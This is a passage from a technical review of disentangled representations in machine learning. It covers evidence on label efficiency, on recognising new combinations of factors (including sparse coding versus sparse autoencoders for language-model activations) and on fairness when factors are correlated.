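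"Few examples" has an unusual meaning in this study. The researchers counted everything up to 20,000 training steps as the few-sample regime. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so that regime extends to 640,000 puzzles, and their earliest measurement came after 32,000 puzzles. The study is good evidence that disentanglement speeds up learning on this task, but we can't infer much from it about learning from a hundred labels.

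The disentanglement scores that best predicted early accuracy mainly measure whether each coordinate responds to only one factor. Scores that mainly measure whether each factor sits in a single coordinate were much weaker predictors. It may therefore be acceptable for a factor to occupy several coordinates, as the properties that Mueller and colleagues traced through SAE latents did, provided that those coordinates don't also respond to other factors.

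*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeats the experiment on Shapes3D with weakly supervised encoders. Better encoders again helped only when the solver had been trained on relatively few puzzles.

### Why sparse tasks and sparse classifiers matter

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions under which disentanglement should reduce the number of labels needed. Mixing a representation's coordinates with an invertible matrix leaves the same linear classifiers available. They proved that maximum likelihood training without a penalty on the weights also selects the same classifier, however many training examples there are, provided the best fit is unique. Under these conditions, a perfectly disentangled representation has no advantage over a linearly mixed version of it.

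The result changes if the classifier may use only a few coordinates. Take four independent factors $z_1$ to $z_4$ with equal spread, and mix them as follows:

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4) \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1+z_2-z_3-z_4)$$

$$x_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1-z_2+z_3-z_4) \qquad x_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1-z_2-z_3+z_4)$$

Suppose the task is to predict the object's size, $z_1$. A linear rule needs one weight on the disentangled code but four on the mixed code, where the correct rule is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$. A rule that uses only one coordinate can still predict size perfectly from the disentangled code, but from the mixed code it can explain at most a quarter of the variation in size.

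Lachapelle and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Estimation error comes from fitting chance patterns in a small training set, and restricting the classifier reduces it for both representations. Approximation error arises when the restriction rules out the correct answer. If the task depends on few factors, restricting the classifier on a disentangled representation reduces estimation error without adding approximation error. With many examples, estimation error is small even without the restriction, so the advantage disappears.

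If the task were instead to predict the sum of all four factors, a predictor would need only one weight on the mixed coordinate $x_1$ but four on the disentangled code. Disentanglement therefore saves labels only to the extent that the tasks people care about depend on a few of the separated factors.

In a simulation, the researchers trained linear models with L1 and L2 penalties on both kinds of representation. The L1 penalty with the disentangled representation did best when 5% of the factors mattered and examples were very scarce. All the combinations performed similarly once there were enough examples. This fits Ng's theorem about irrelevant features. *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization* (2026) contains a similar derivation, but it assumes a perfectly disentangled code and a task that depends on few factors. It therefore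 does not show that a real encoder will reduce the number of labelled examples needed.

Lachapelle and colleagues' test on photographs was less favourable. They used *mini*ImageNet, a standard benchmark for learning new categories from a few pictures, with at most 25 labelled examples per task and about 16,000 features. Sparse classifiers matched the accuracy of ordinary ones while using only part of the representation, but accuracy fell when the researchers made them sparser. Sparsity made the classifier simpler but didn't reduce the number of labels needed. The true factors behind these photographs are unknown, so the experiment can't show whether the features were disentangled.

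The same paper also shows how to learn a disentangled representation when many tasks share it and each depends on a different small set of factors. Training the representation so that every task's classifier can be as sparse as possible disentangles it, under some further assumptions. This worked on tasks built from Shapes3D, even when the factors were strongly correlated. The method requires labels for many tasks, so it is most useful to someone who already has them and expects more tasks of the same kind.

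### Separation or information?

Both of the 2019 studies relied heavily on correlations, which may reflect how informative the representations were rather than how disentangled they were. A representation is more informative than another if a simple classifier can recover the factors from it more accurately. Informative representations should help with later tasks whether or not they are disentangled. Several disentanglement scores may partly measure informativeness, because computing them involves training classifiers to predict the factors. Locatello and colleagues raised this doubt about their own correlations with accuracy.

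Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, tested the alternative on the visual puzzles. They trained 360 encoders with disentanglement methods and another 360 with BYOL, a general-purpose method that trains a network to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly. BYOL does nothing to encourage separate coordinates. The team then trained 7,200 puzzle solvers, half of them relation networks like those in the 2019 study and half transformers. The best encoder of each type gave these accuracies:

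| Data set | Puzzle solver | Best disentanglement method | Best BYOL encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Relation network | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Shapes3D | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Modified dSprites | Relation network | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Modified dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% |

The BYOL encoders were far less disentangled. On Shapes3D they scored 0.12 to 0.13 on a measure where the best disentanglement encoders scored 0.60 to 0.68. Solvers still learned about equally fast from both types of encoder.

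Nai and colleagues measured informativeness by how accurately a linear model could recover the factors. Informativeness predicted puzzle accuracy better than disentanglement did for both types of encoder. Among BYOL encoders, the correlation between disentanglement and accuracy was weak or negative.

They then tested whether disentanglement still helps when encoders are equally informative. For each encoder trained with a disentanglement method, they found the five others with the most similar linear accuracy and subtracted their average disentanglement score from its own. The adjusted scores correlated only mildly with puzzle accuracy, and the extra benefit appeared only in roughly the first 2,000 training steps, or 64,000 puzzles.

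Informativeness seems to explain most of the reported benefit on the puzzles better than disentanglement does. Disentanglement methods may help by making factors easier to read, and matching encoders on readability would hide that help, but BYOL shows that factors can be readable without separate coordinates. The experiment does not rule out the narrower benefit that Lachapelle and colleagues predict, because neither type of solver had to rely on a few coordinates and both saw thousands of examples.

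Which property matters can depend on the classifier and the data. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) compares several scores by how well they predict the accuracy of a random forest, another method based on decision trees, trained on 1,000 examples. When the factors were independent, several scores predicted accuracy reasonably well. When the factors depended on one another, as they usually do outside artificial data sets, a score called sufficiency was the most reliable. Roughly, it measures whether a coordinate captures all the information about its factor. Sufficiency combines informativeness with separation, so this result is not clear evidence for either one alone.

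### Tests with newer models

Encoders have improved a great deal since 2019, so newer studies can address the concern that the early models were poorly disentangled. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) introduced DyGA, a method based on diffusion models (image generators that turn noise into pictures step by step), and tested it with boosted trees and few labels. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) applies the same test to a newer method and four earlier ones. The table shows each method's score on a standard measure of disentanglement, where 1 is perfect, and its accuracy with 100 labels divided by its accuracy with 10,000, which is the ratio Locatello and colleagues used.

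| Method | Shapes3D: disentanglement | Shapes3D: accuracy kept | MPI3D-toy: disentanglement | MPI3D-toy: accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.72 | 73.2% | 0.34 | 70.0% |
| FDAE | 0.92 | 74.6% | 0.53 | 74.5% |
| DyGA | 0.94 | 86.3% | 0.63 | 75.7% |
| EncDiff | 0.97 | 77.2% | 0.69 | 70.1% |
| Flow matching | 0.98 | 89.0% | 0.71 | 75.9% |

On both data sets, the most disentangled method kept the largest share of its accuracy and the least disentangled kept the smallest, which is more encouraging than the 2019 result. But EncDiff was more disentangled than DyGA on both and kept clearly less. On MPI3D-toy, disentanglement more than doubled from the lowest method to the highest, while the share of accuracy kept rose by only six percentage points. As with the two invented models, the comparison gives ratios without the accuracies behind them. It also lacks a general-purpose baseline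 such as BYOL, since all five methods aim at disentanglement, and it uses boosted trees, the type of classifier most likely to benefit. We see this as modest support for the claim that disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed on artificial images.

Classifiers can be less accurate on real images when they use disentangled representations. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) compressed the features of a large pretrained vision network into ten disentangled coordinates. On WHOI15, a data set whose images contain multiple cells, classifiers did worse with these coordinates than with the original features. The paper suggests that the images may vary in more ways than its factors covered. The compression may also have reduced accuracy, so the loss isn't necessarily due to disentanglement itself.

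But making information easier to extract can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks that predict the properties of molecules. A linear model trained on representations from one network, PaiNN, explained 30% of the variation in a geometric property with 50 labelled examples. With representations from another, SchNet, it explained only 26% even with 2,000 examples. The paper calls PaiNN's representations "linearly disentangled", but this term describes how well a linear model can extract the geometry and doesn't require each factor to have its own coordinate. The two networks also have different designs, and SchNet may just retain less geometric information.

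Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, came closer to isolating what a later task needs. They trained pairs of image networks to do almost equally well on an original task, and gave one network in each pair additional training to preserve distinctions that later tasks were expected to require. This training did not require each distinction to have its own coordinate. It raised performance on new tasks that depended on those distinctions by 0.17 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when labels were scarce. With full data the gain was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The additional training itself used labels for the distinctions, which offsets part of the later saving in labels.

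Meng and colleagues also proved that applying one reversible change of coordinates to every representation does no harm if the later classifier can take any form. When they applied a different reversible change to each image's representation, performance fell from 0.41 to 0.02, although no information had been lost. It returned to 0.41 when they undid the changes. A classifier therefore needs the coordinates to mean the same thing from one example to the next. This requirement is weaker than disentanglement, and an ordinary trained network usually meets it. The proof does not cover classifiers restricted to a few coordinates, for which disentangled representations still have a theoretical advantage.

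## Recognising new combinations of familiar factors

Someone who has seen red squares and blue circles can recognise a blue square at first sight, even though that combination of colour and shape is new. Researchers call this ability compositional or combinatorial generalisation. It matters because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with ten values each have only 100 values in total but ten billion combinations, so no training set can contain more than a small share of them.

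Disentanglement should help with recognising new combinations if the encoder handles them correctly. Suppose an encoder has one coordinate for colour and another for shape, and its training data included no blue squares. If it encodes a blue square correctly, both coordinates take familiar values, and a classifier that reads only the shape coordinate can ignore the colour. But disentanglement scores are usually computed on images similar to the training data. An encoder can separate colour from shape on all of those images and still give a blue square the code of a blue circle.

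### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Test images can differ from the training images in several ways. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, distinguish three, which hearts and squares of different sizes can illustrate:

| Type of test | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Small and large hearts | Medium hearts |
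| Recombination | Small hearts and large squares | Large hearts and small squares |
| Extrapolation | Small and medium hearts | Large hearts |

Of recombination, extrapolation and interpolation, only recombination tests composition directly. In extrapolation, the model has never seen the factor value it needs, so it has nothing to recombine. In interpolation, it can often succeed by blending similar training images. The same is true of some recombination tests, because the missing combination closely resembles combinations in the training set.

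### Narrow and wide gaps in the training data

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, varied how much they left out. They trained image models on dSprites and Shapes3D and asked them to reconstruct the missing images. On dSprites, they created three kinds of gap:

- **A narrow gap.** They divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one. The models never saw ellipses of a certain size and rotation in the bottom-right corner, but they saw very similar ellipses.
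- **A wide gap.** They removed every square in the right half of the image, whatever its size, rotation or height. This is about a sixth of the data set. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **Extrapolation.** They removed everything in the right half.

The team varied disentanglement by using ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and a related method called FactorVAE, with several penalty strengths. They also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, which amount to a perfectly disentangled code.

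All the models filled the narrow gap, and the entangled ones tended to do it slightly better. None filled the wide gap or extrapolated. Disentanglement affected only the kind of mistake the models made. When asked for a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The decoder with perfect codes had a lower average error than the others but still failed to draw the missing combination.

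Reconstruction may put little pressure on a model to combine factors, so the researchers tried a task that requires combining them. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and must redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The table gives the error as a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on missing images |
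|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Wide gap | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Training on the new task gave the model highly disentangled codes without any extra penalty, but it still failed on the wide gap. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by overall similarity to training images. This would explain why earlier work seemed more encouraging. One earlier model could draw a room in a combination of colours it had never seen, but it was unclear from the report how many similar rooms were in the training set.

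### Where the failure occurs

A model that draws the wrong shape might have encoded the input incorrectly, or it might have drawn the wrong image from a correct code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the codes to find out which. They used the redrawing task again because it reliably produces disentangled models, with scores typically above 0.95. They left three broad sets of combinations out of the training data: squares on the right in dSprites, blue and purple pills in Shapes3D, and cylinders in high positions in MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm.

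The encoders gave the wrong codes to combinations missing from the training data. Their codes for squares on the right were too close to the codes for shapes that had appeared there in training, so the decoder drew something like an ellipse in the correct position. The reconstructions usually had the right colour and position but the wrong shape.

Two further experiments ruled out the decoder as the cause. In one, the researchers trained encoders with labels to output the true factor values, so the target code was perfectly disentangled. In the other, they trained a whole model on all the data, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder on the data with the gap. The encoders failed both times. The 2021 decoder had failed even with perfect codes, so either half of a model can cause the problem.

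The models handled some wide gaps, succeeding when the missing combination was a floor colour with a wall colour, or an object's shape with the background colour. Montero and colleagues point out that these factors affect different pixels. A model can learn to read the floor colour from the bottom of the image and the wall colour from the top, without working out how the two interact. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so a model has to learn what a square looks like wherever it appears.

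The distinction also explains why other researchers had reported success with a special decoder. The 2022 team reproduced that success on images of a single circle, where no training image had the circle at the centre. The same design failed when the images could contain either a triangle or a square and only squares were missing from the centre in training. A model with discrete coordinates, which might suit shapes better, also failed on dSprites.

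We think the contrast between interacting and non-interacting factors is the most useful result in these two studies, because we can use it to predict when disentangled models will seem to handle new combinations. It also means that success with floor and wall colours, which don't interact, is weak evidence that a model can recombine factors that do.

### Simple classifiers on new combinations

Drawing an image is harder than recognising what it shows, so a representation that fails at drawing might still be good enough for recognition. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested recognition with few labels. They trained encoders without labels on a random 10% of the images in dSprites and in the photographic version of MPI3D. They then trained linear models to predict each factor from 100, 500 or 1,000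 labelled examples, and tested them on the other 90% of the images, which were all new combinations.

They compared two disentanglement methods, the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE, with emergent language. In emergent language, a "speaker" network describes each image in a short sequence of symbols, usually up to ten from a vocabulary of 256, and a "listener" network reconstructs the image from the message. The symbols have no meaning at first, but the hope is that the networks will develop something like words for the factors and combine them.

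Disentanglement did not help the models recognise new combinations. On dSprites, a larger β generally raised the disentanglement scores but made the linear models worse on new combinations, and the best results usually came from β = 0, which removes the penalty. None of the four disentanglement scores was positively correlated with accuracy. The linear models often did worse with the supposedly disentangled coordinates as input than with the layers just before or after them. The main conclusions were the same with boosted trees, which should gain more from separate coordinates.

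Emergent language did better, particularly with 100 or 500 labels. A linear model could not use the messages directly, but it generalised well from the listener's internal summary of each message. On MPI3D, the advantage over the β = 0 autoencoder grew when the researchers halved the unlabelled training data.

The reason emergent language helps is less clear. The seven factors in MPI3D have 100 values in total, so a seven-word message from a 100-word vocabulary could name each factor's value in a fixed order. The networks did not learn such a code, and a standard measure of how language-like their messages were did not strongly predict accuracy. Performance fell when the researchers made the messages a fixed length and stopped choosing symbols at random during training. The benefit may therefore come partly from the noisy, discrete bottleneck rather than from words that correspond to factors.

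The study provides limited evidence about disentanglement for two reasons. A larger β also removes information from the code, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of disentanglement. Nai and colleagues' results on visual puzzles suggest that the lost information could be the main cause. The gaps were also scattered at random, which made them fairly easy to fill. For any missing dSprites image, 31 others differ from it only in horizontal position, and on average about three of them would be in the training set. Disentangled codes gave no advantage even when the gaps were this easy to fill.

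### Broader tests, including robots

Schott and colleagues widened the comparison to 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models. The approaches included unsupervised and weakly supervised disentanglement, ordinary supervised networks, networks designed to respect symmetries such as rotation, and large networks already trained on millions of photographs. They tested each on predicting the factor values of images that involved recombination, interpolation or extrapolation. All performed poorly, and did worse still on more realistic images.

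When a factor took a value outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it. A model that had seen only small and medium hearts, for example, would tend to call a large heart medium. If only one factor was outside its range, the models still predicted the other factors fairly accurately. This is a limited form of the modularity that disentanglement researchers want, and ordinary supervised networks showed it too.

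*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tests disentangled representations on robot images. As Xu and colleagues note, the paper's tests concern interpolation and extrapolation, so they bear less directly on new combinations.

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Träuble and colleagues trained 240 representations and more than 10,000 policies that used them to control agents from visual input. How well a representation generalised on a simple proxy task predicted how well the agents that used it would generalise. Someone choosing between encoders can therefore learn a good deal from a simple test under the expected shift, without training an agent on each one. Xu and colleagues similarly advise measuring generalisation directly instead of relying on a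 disentanglement score.

### Why a perfect code can still fail

It is puzzling that the decoder failed with perfect codes, since they gave it exactly the information it needed. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of failure in a task simple enough to analyse in detail. A network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and must draw a single blurry dot at that position in an $N \times N$ pixel image. The training set contains every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but no dots in a square region at the centre. The researchers supplied the coordinates in several formats, always with separate inputs for $x$ and $y$.

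The networks drew dots well in the positions they had trained on. When asked for a dot far inside the region missing from training, they drew several dots, in a pattern resembling an overlay of training images with the right $x$ and training images with the right $y$.

The difference from correct behaviour is like the difference between "or" and "and". At pixel $(u, v)$, the brightness of a dot with width $s$ is

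$$e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2+(v-y)^2}{2s^2}} = e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2}{2s^2}} \times e^{-\frac{(v-y)^2}{2s^2}}$$

The first factor on the right describes a vertical stripe at $x$ and the second a horizontal stripe at $y$. Their product is bright only where the stripes cross, so a network that could draw the two stripes and multiply them could place a dot anywhere. The trained networks instead added together images that matched the request in $x$ or in $y$. Liang and colleagues also traced the two coordinates through the network and found that successive layers mixed them again. Training did not require later layers to preserve the disentangled code present at the input.

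They found two ways to make the networks compose. The first changes the architecture so that each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ gets its own image-sized grid of weights, and adds a penalty that pushes every grid towards a simple pattern. The grids then develop stripes. One part of the penalty penalises grids with many independent patterns, and the other penalises grids that single out individual positions. Without the penalty, error was lowest on familiar positions and highest on missing ones. Using both parts gave the best results on missing positions and kept the error on familiar ones low.

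The second remedy was to add $N$ vertical and $N$ horizontal stripes to the training set, so that the network practised drawing each coordinate separately. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign when it received both coordinates, because it added the stripes together. Once it had also seen a modest number of dots elsewhere in the image, it drew proper dots in the missing region.

The stripes also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. The number of examples required to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly with $N^3$ for a network trained only on dots, while the total with stripes grew in proportion to $N$. Doubling the image width therefore multiplies the data requirement by about eight with dots alone and by two with stripes.

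Both remedies make the network represent each factor separately in the same space as the output. Separating the factors only earlier in the network was not enough.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond dots. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but any picture of a square also gives it a position. The shape-and-position gaps that the earlier models could not handle may therefore need a different remedy. The researchers do not claim that their remedy is universal, and they leave tests on standard data sets and large models to future work.

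### Superposition makes new combinations harder

The image experiments used codes with enough coordinates for every factor. In language models, superposition creates another problem for classifiers. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear rule about concepts may have no linear equivalent in the activations.

The earlier toy layer, with French at $(1, 0)$, poetry at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and arithmetic at $(-0.5, -0.87)$, can show how this happens. Let $f$, $p$ and $a$ be the strengths of these concepts in a text, each between 0 and 1. The activations are

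$$x_1 = f - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}a \qquad x_2 = 0.87\,(p - a)$$

Suppose we want to flag texts in which French is stronger than 0.5. The training set contains French poems and poems about arithmetic, but no French texts about arithmetic. A linear probe with weights 1 and 0.58 computes

$$x_1 + 0.58\,x_2 = f - a$$

In every training text, $f$ or $a$ is zero, so $f - a$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $f$ does, and the probe makes no mistakes. But a French text about arithmetic, with both concepts at full strength, scores 0, and the probe misses it. The probe uses the absence of arithmetic as evidence of French, and the training data contained no examples that would have corrected this.

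Training on all the combinations would not fully solve the problem. A text with French at 0.6 and poetry at 1 has the activation $(0.1, 0.87)$, and one with French at 0.6 and arithmetic at 1 has $(0.1, -0.87)$. A correct rule flags both. But any linear rule that flags both also flags the point halfway between them, $(0.1, 0)$, which is the activation of a text with French at 0.1 and nothing else.

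We can still recover the concepts if we know their directions and assume that at most two are present. For the activation $(0.5, -0.87)$, the only solution is then French at 1 and arithmetic at 1. The assumption makes this solution unique whether or not French and arithmetic have ever appeared together before.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a larger case, with a million concepts and 100 active at once. The standard formulas suggest that about 920 dimensions are enough for a nonlinear method, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model layer has about 4,000. The two estimates are rough because they ignore unknown constants in the formulas.

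### The amortisation gap

An SAE is a nonlinear method, so it might seem well suited to this problem. But its encoder is a fixed calculation, learned from a training set and applied once to each activation. The older method, sparse coding, solves a new problem for every activation $y$. Given a dictionary $W$, whose columns are the concept directions, it looks for the strengths $h$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Wh\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

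The two terms are a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, as in SAE training. The FISTA algorithm starts with all the strengths at zero. It then adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinks them and sets the smallest to zero, repeating these steps 100 times or more. If activating one concept makes another unnecessary, later repetitions can correct for it.

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by replacing this fresh calculation with a fixed encoder, which an SAE learns once during training and reuses for every input. The gap should widen on new combinations of concepts, because the encoder may depend on which concepts appeared together in its training data, whereas FISTA needs only the dictionary.

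The researchers tested this on synthetic activations with known concepts. In training, a target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and in testing only with concepts from the other half. A classifier predicted from each method's output whether the target concept's strength was above 0.5.

With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained enough information to recognise them. Sparse coding with a dictionary learned from data reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. This dictionary was learned by alternately updating the strengths and the directions. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

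More data helped sparse coding but not SAEs. A test with 100 concepts measured how closely each method's latents followed the true concepts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sparse coding rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two types of SAE levelled off at 0.35–0.45, and a third got worse. With at least 1,000 samples, sparse coding was 88% accurate on new combinations, compared with 68% for the linear probe and less for the SAEs.

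To test whether the encoders caused the low recovery scores, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Scores changed little, remaining at about 0.15–0.4, compared with 0.75–0.95 for sparse coding with its own dictionary. The SAEs had mostly learned the wrong directions, and computing the latents more accurately could not correct that. The TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, was a partial exception, since its directions were close to the true ones with 100 concepts.

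The name "amortisation gap" is therefore somewhat misleading, since the larger problem is learning the dictionary. Sparse coding has this problem too. With 5,000 concepts, neither method found the right directions. With 10,000, the recovery score of sparse coding fell to about 0.3, and it did worse than the linear probe on the classification task. A language model may well have far more than 10,000 concepts.

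On real language models, the differences were small. The researchers trained classifiers for eight text data sets on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with a linear probe and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight data sets and the probe on six. On the smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding averaged 92.4% and the other two methods each averaged 92.2%.

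These tests used ordinary held-out texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suspect that the failures in the synthetic data explain why SAE probes do badly under distribution shift in real text, but nobody has shown this, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. The linear probe's score of 95.6% suggests that superposition does little to hinder detecting these concepts under ordinary conditions.

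### Is separation necessary or sufficient?

A network can represent factors separately and still fail on new combinations of them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that gave networks perfectly disentangled codes or trained encoders to produce them, because these rule out partial disentanglement as the cause of failure. Networks failed in these experiments when the combinations missing from training covered a wide range and the factors affected the same pixels.

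Models don't need to separate the factors in the easier cases either. Entangled models handled narrow gaps in the training data at least as well as disentangled ones, and Xu and colleagues' autoencoders usually did best when trained without a disentanglement penalty.

The evidence on harder cases is less complete. The methods that succeeded there used some form of separation. Liang and colleagues' networks drew each coordinate as its own stripe, and sparse coding worked when it had accurate concept directions. But these results don't show that separation is necessary. Montero and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently rich training set could produce composition without disentangled representations, and experiments on toy images can't rule that out for large models. As recently as August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* described the relationship between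 disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

Separating the factors seems most useful when later layers also preserve them and the system combines them correctly. A disentanglement score or a set of latents with clear meanings provides little evidence of either. A developer who needs a classifier to handle new combinations should hold some out of training and test on them, choosing combinations different enough from the training data that the classifier can't rely on similar examples.

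## Fairness and the removal of unwanted information

A classifier can also go wrong by using information it should ignore, such as a person's gender when the task is to recognise their profession. If a representation gives gender its own coordinate, the classifier might be less likely to rely on it, and if it still does, someone could find that coordinate and delete it. Disentanglement researchers have mostly tested whether separating the information reduces this reliance, while SAE researchers have mostly tested deletion.

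### Unfair predictions from balanced data

Correlations in the training data can cause unfairness, but it can also arise without them. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* that even the most accurate possible classifier can be unfair when the target and the sensitive attribute are independent, because the classifier receives only an observation that may depend on both.

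Their proof uses an observation that is positive only when the target and the attribute are both positive. For example, suppose 400 people apply for a job, half from the city and half from the countryside, and half of each group is qualified. The qualifying exam takes place only in the city, so rural applicants have no certificate:

| Applicants | Number | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, city | 100 | Yes |
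| Unqualified, city | 100 | No |
| Qualified, countryside | 100 | No |
| Unqualified, countryside | 100 | No |

If the certificate is the only input, the most accurate rule is to accept everyone who has one. This rule is right about 300 of the 400 applicants, but it accepts half of the city applicants and none of the rural ones. No representation can fix this, because the input does not distinguish qualified rural applicants from unqualified ones.

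Disentanglement can help when the input mixes wanted and unwanted information. Let $y$ be 1 for qualified applicants and $s$ be 1 for city applicants, with 0 otherwise, and suppose a representation has the coordinates $y+s$ and $y-s$. A classifier that checks only whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 accepts every city applicant but only the qualified rural ones. A classifier that adds the two coordinates gets $2y$ and can be accurate and fair, but training may not find that rule. If $y$ has its own coordinate, the simplest accurate rule is also fair.

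Locatello and colleagues measured unfairness by how far predictions depart from demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group:

$$\text{unfairness}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} TV\big(p(\hat{y}),\ p(\hat{y}\mid s)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of values of the sensitive attribute, and $TV$ is the total variation distance. For a yes-or-no prediction, this distance is the difference between the two rates of "yes". In the certificate example, the acceptance rate is 25% overall, 50% for the city and 0% for the countryside. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 25 percentage points, so the unfairness is 0.25.

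The team computed this score for 12,600 representations from the large 2019 disentanglement study. For each representation, they used every pair of factors in turn as target and sensitive attribute, and trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the target. This produced more than 90,000 classifiers. Average unfairness reached 15–25% for some representations on five of the seven data sets, although the factors were independent.

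Representations that scored higher on disentanglement tended to be fairer on all seven data sets, for five of the six disentanglement scores. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor. DCI Disentanglement, the score that correlated most strongly with fairness, is meant to measure much the same property, so the result depends partly on how disentanglement is measured.

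Accuracy could explain the correlation, since the more disentangled representations also allowed more accurate predictions. To adjust for accuracy, the researchers compared each representation with the five closest to it in accuracy, as Nai and colleagues later did for visual puzzles. The correlation between disentanglement and fairness weakened but remained on most data sets. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, it disappeared for four of the six scores.

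These results show that the choice of representation affects fairness even when the data are balanced, but not that making a representation more disentangled would make its classifiers fairer. The models also differed in training method, penalty strength and random starting point, and adjusting for accuracy rules out only one alternative explanation. The researchers warn that a different set of models might give a different correlation.

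One of their findings is useful even without a disentanglement score. They trained the same type of classifier on many representations and picked the most accurate classifier. It was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time, and picking it required no labels for the sensitive attribute.

### When the factors are correlated

It is convenient to assume that factors are independent in artificial images, but fairness usually matters most when factors are not independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models to study what happens when two factors are correlated in the training data (*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*).

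Träuble and colleagues use foot length and body height as an example. A VAE's reference distribution treats the coordinates as independent, so a model with one coordinate for foot length and another for height would give too much probability to tall people with tiny feet. A VAE can fit the data better with one coordinate for overall size and another for departures from the usual proportions. They proved that, under their assumptions, a model with independent coordinates can match correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled.

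Their experiments agreed with the theory. On Shapes3D, they made an object's size correlate with the viewing angle and measured how hard it was to separate the two factors in the representation:

| Correlation in the training data | Entanglement of size and angle | After correction with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | – |
| Weak | 0.13 | – |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.17 |

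The median for the other pairs of factors stayed at about 0.09. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, did not reveal the problem. The effect was smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, but unfairness between the correlated factors rose with the strength of the correlation. This is evidence against the idea that unsupervised disentanglement will produce fairness by itself, because the sensitive attribute becomes entangled with the factors that correlate with it.

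The correction in the last column starts from a trained model. The researchers used 100 labelled images to identify the two coordinates that encode the correlated factors, then fitted a linear regression that predicts the true factor values from these coordinates. They replaced the coordinates with the predictions. Using 10,000 labels instead of 100 helped little more. The linear correction failed in some cases, such as when the correlation was spread over more than two coordinates or when a factor had no natural order, as with colour. A nonlinear correction helped in these cases.

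A hundred labels is a small number, but they must include the sensitive attribute. Locatello and colleagues had hoped disentanglement would help when nobody records that attribute.

Träuble and colleagues' other remedy was to train on pairs of images that differ in a single factor. This often produced perfect disentanglement despite the correlation, and it greatly reduced unfairness. Such pairs are easy to obtain from a video of a robot arm. But the researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to vary a person's sex or race while keeping everything else the same.

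*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that, even with labels for every factor, penalising shared information between parts of the code lowers performance when the factors are correlated, because independent parts cannot encode correlated factors accurately. The paper proposes requiring conditional independence instead, which means penalising only the dependence that remains once a factor's value is known.

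### Deleting irrelevant features by hand

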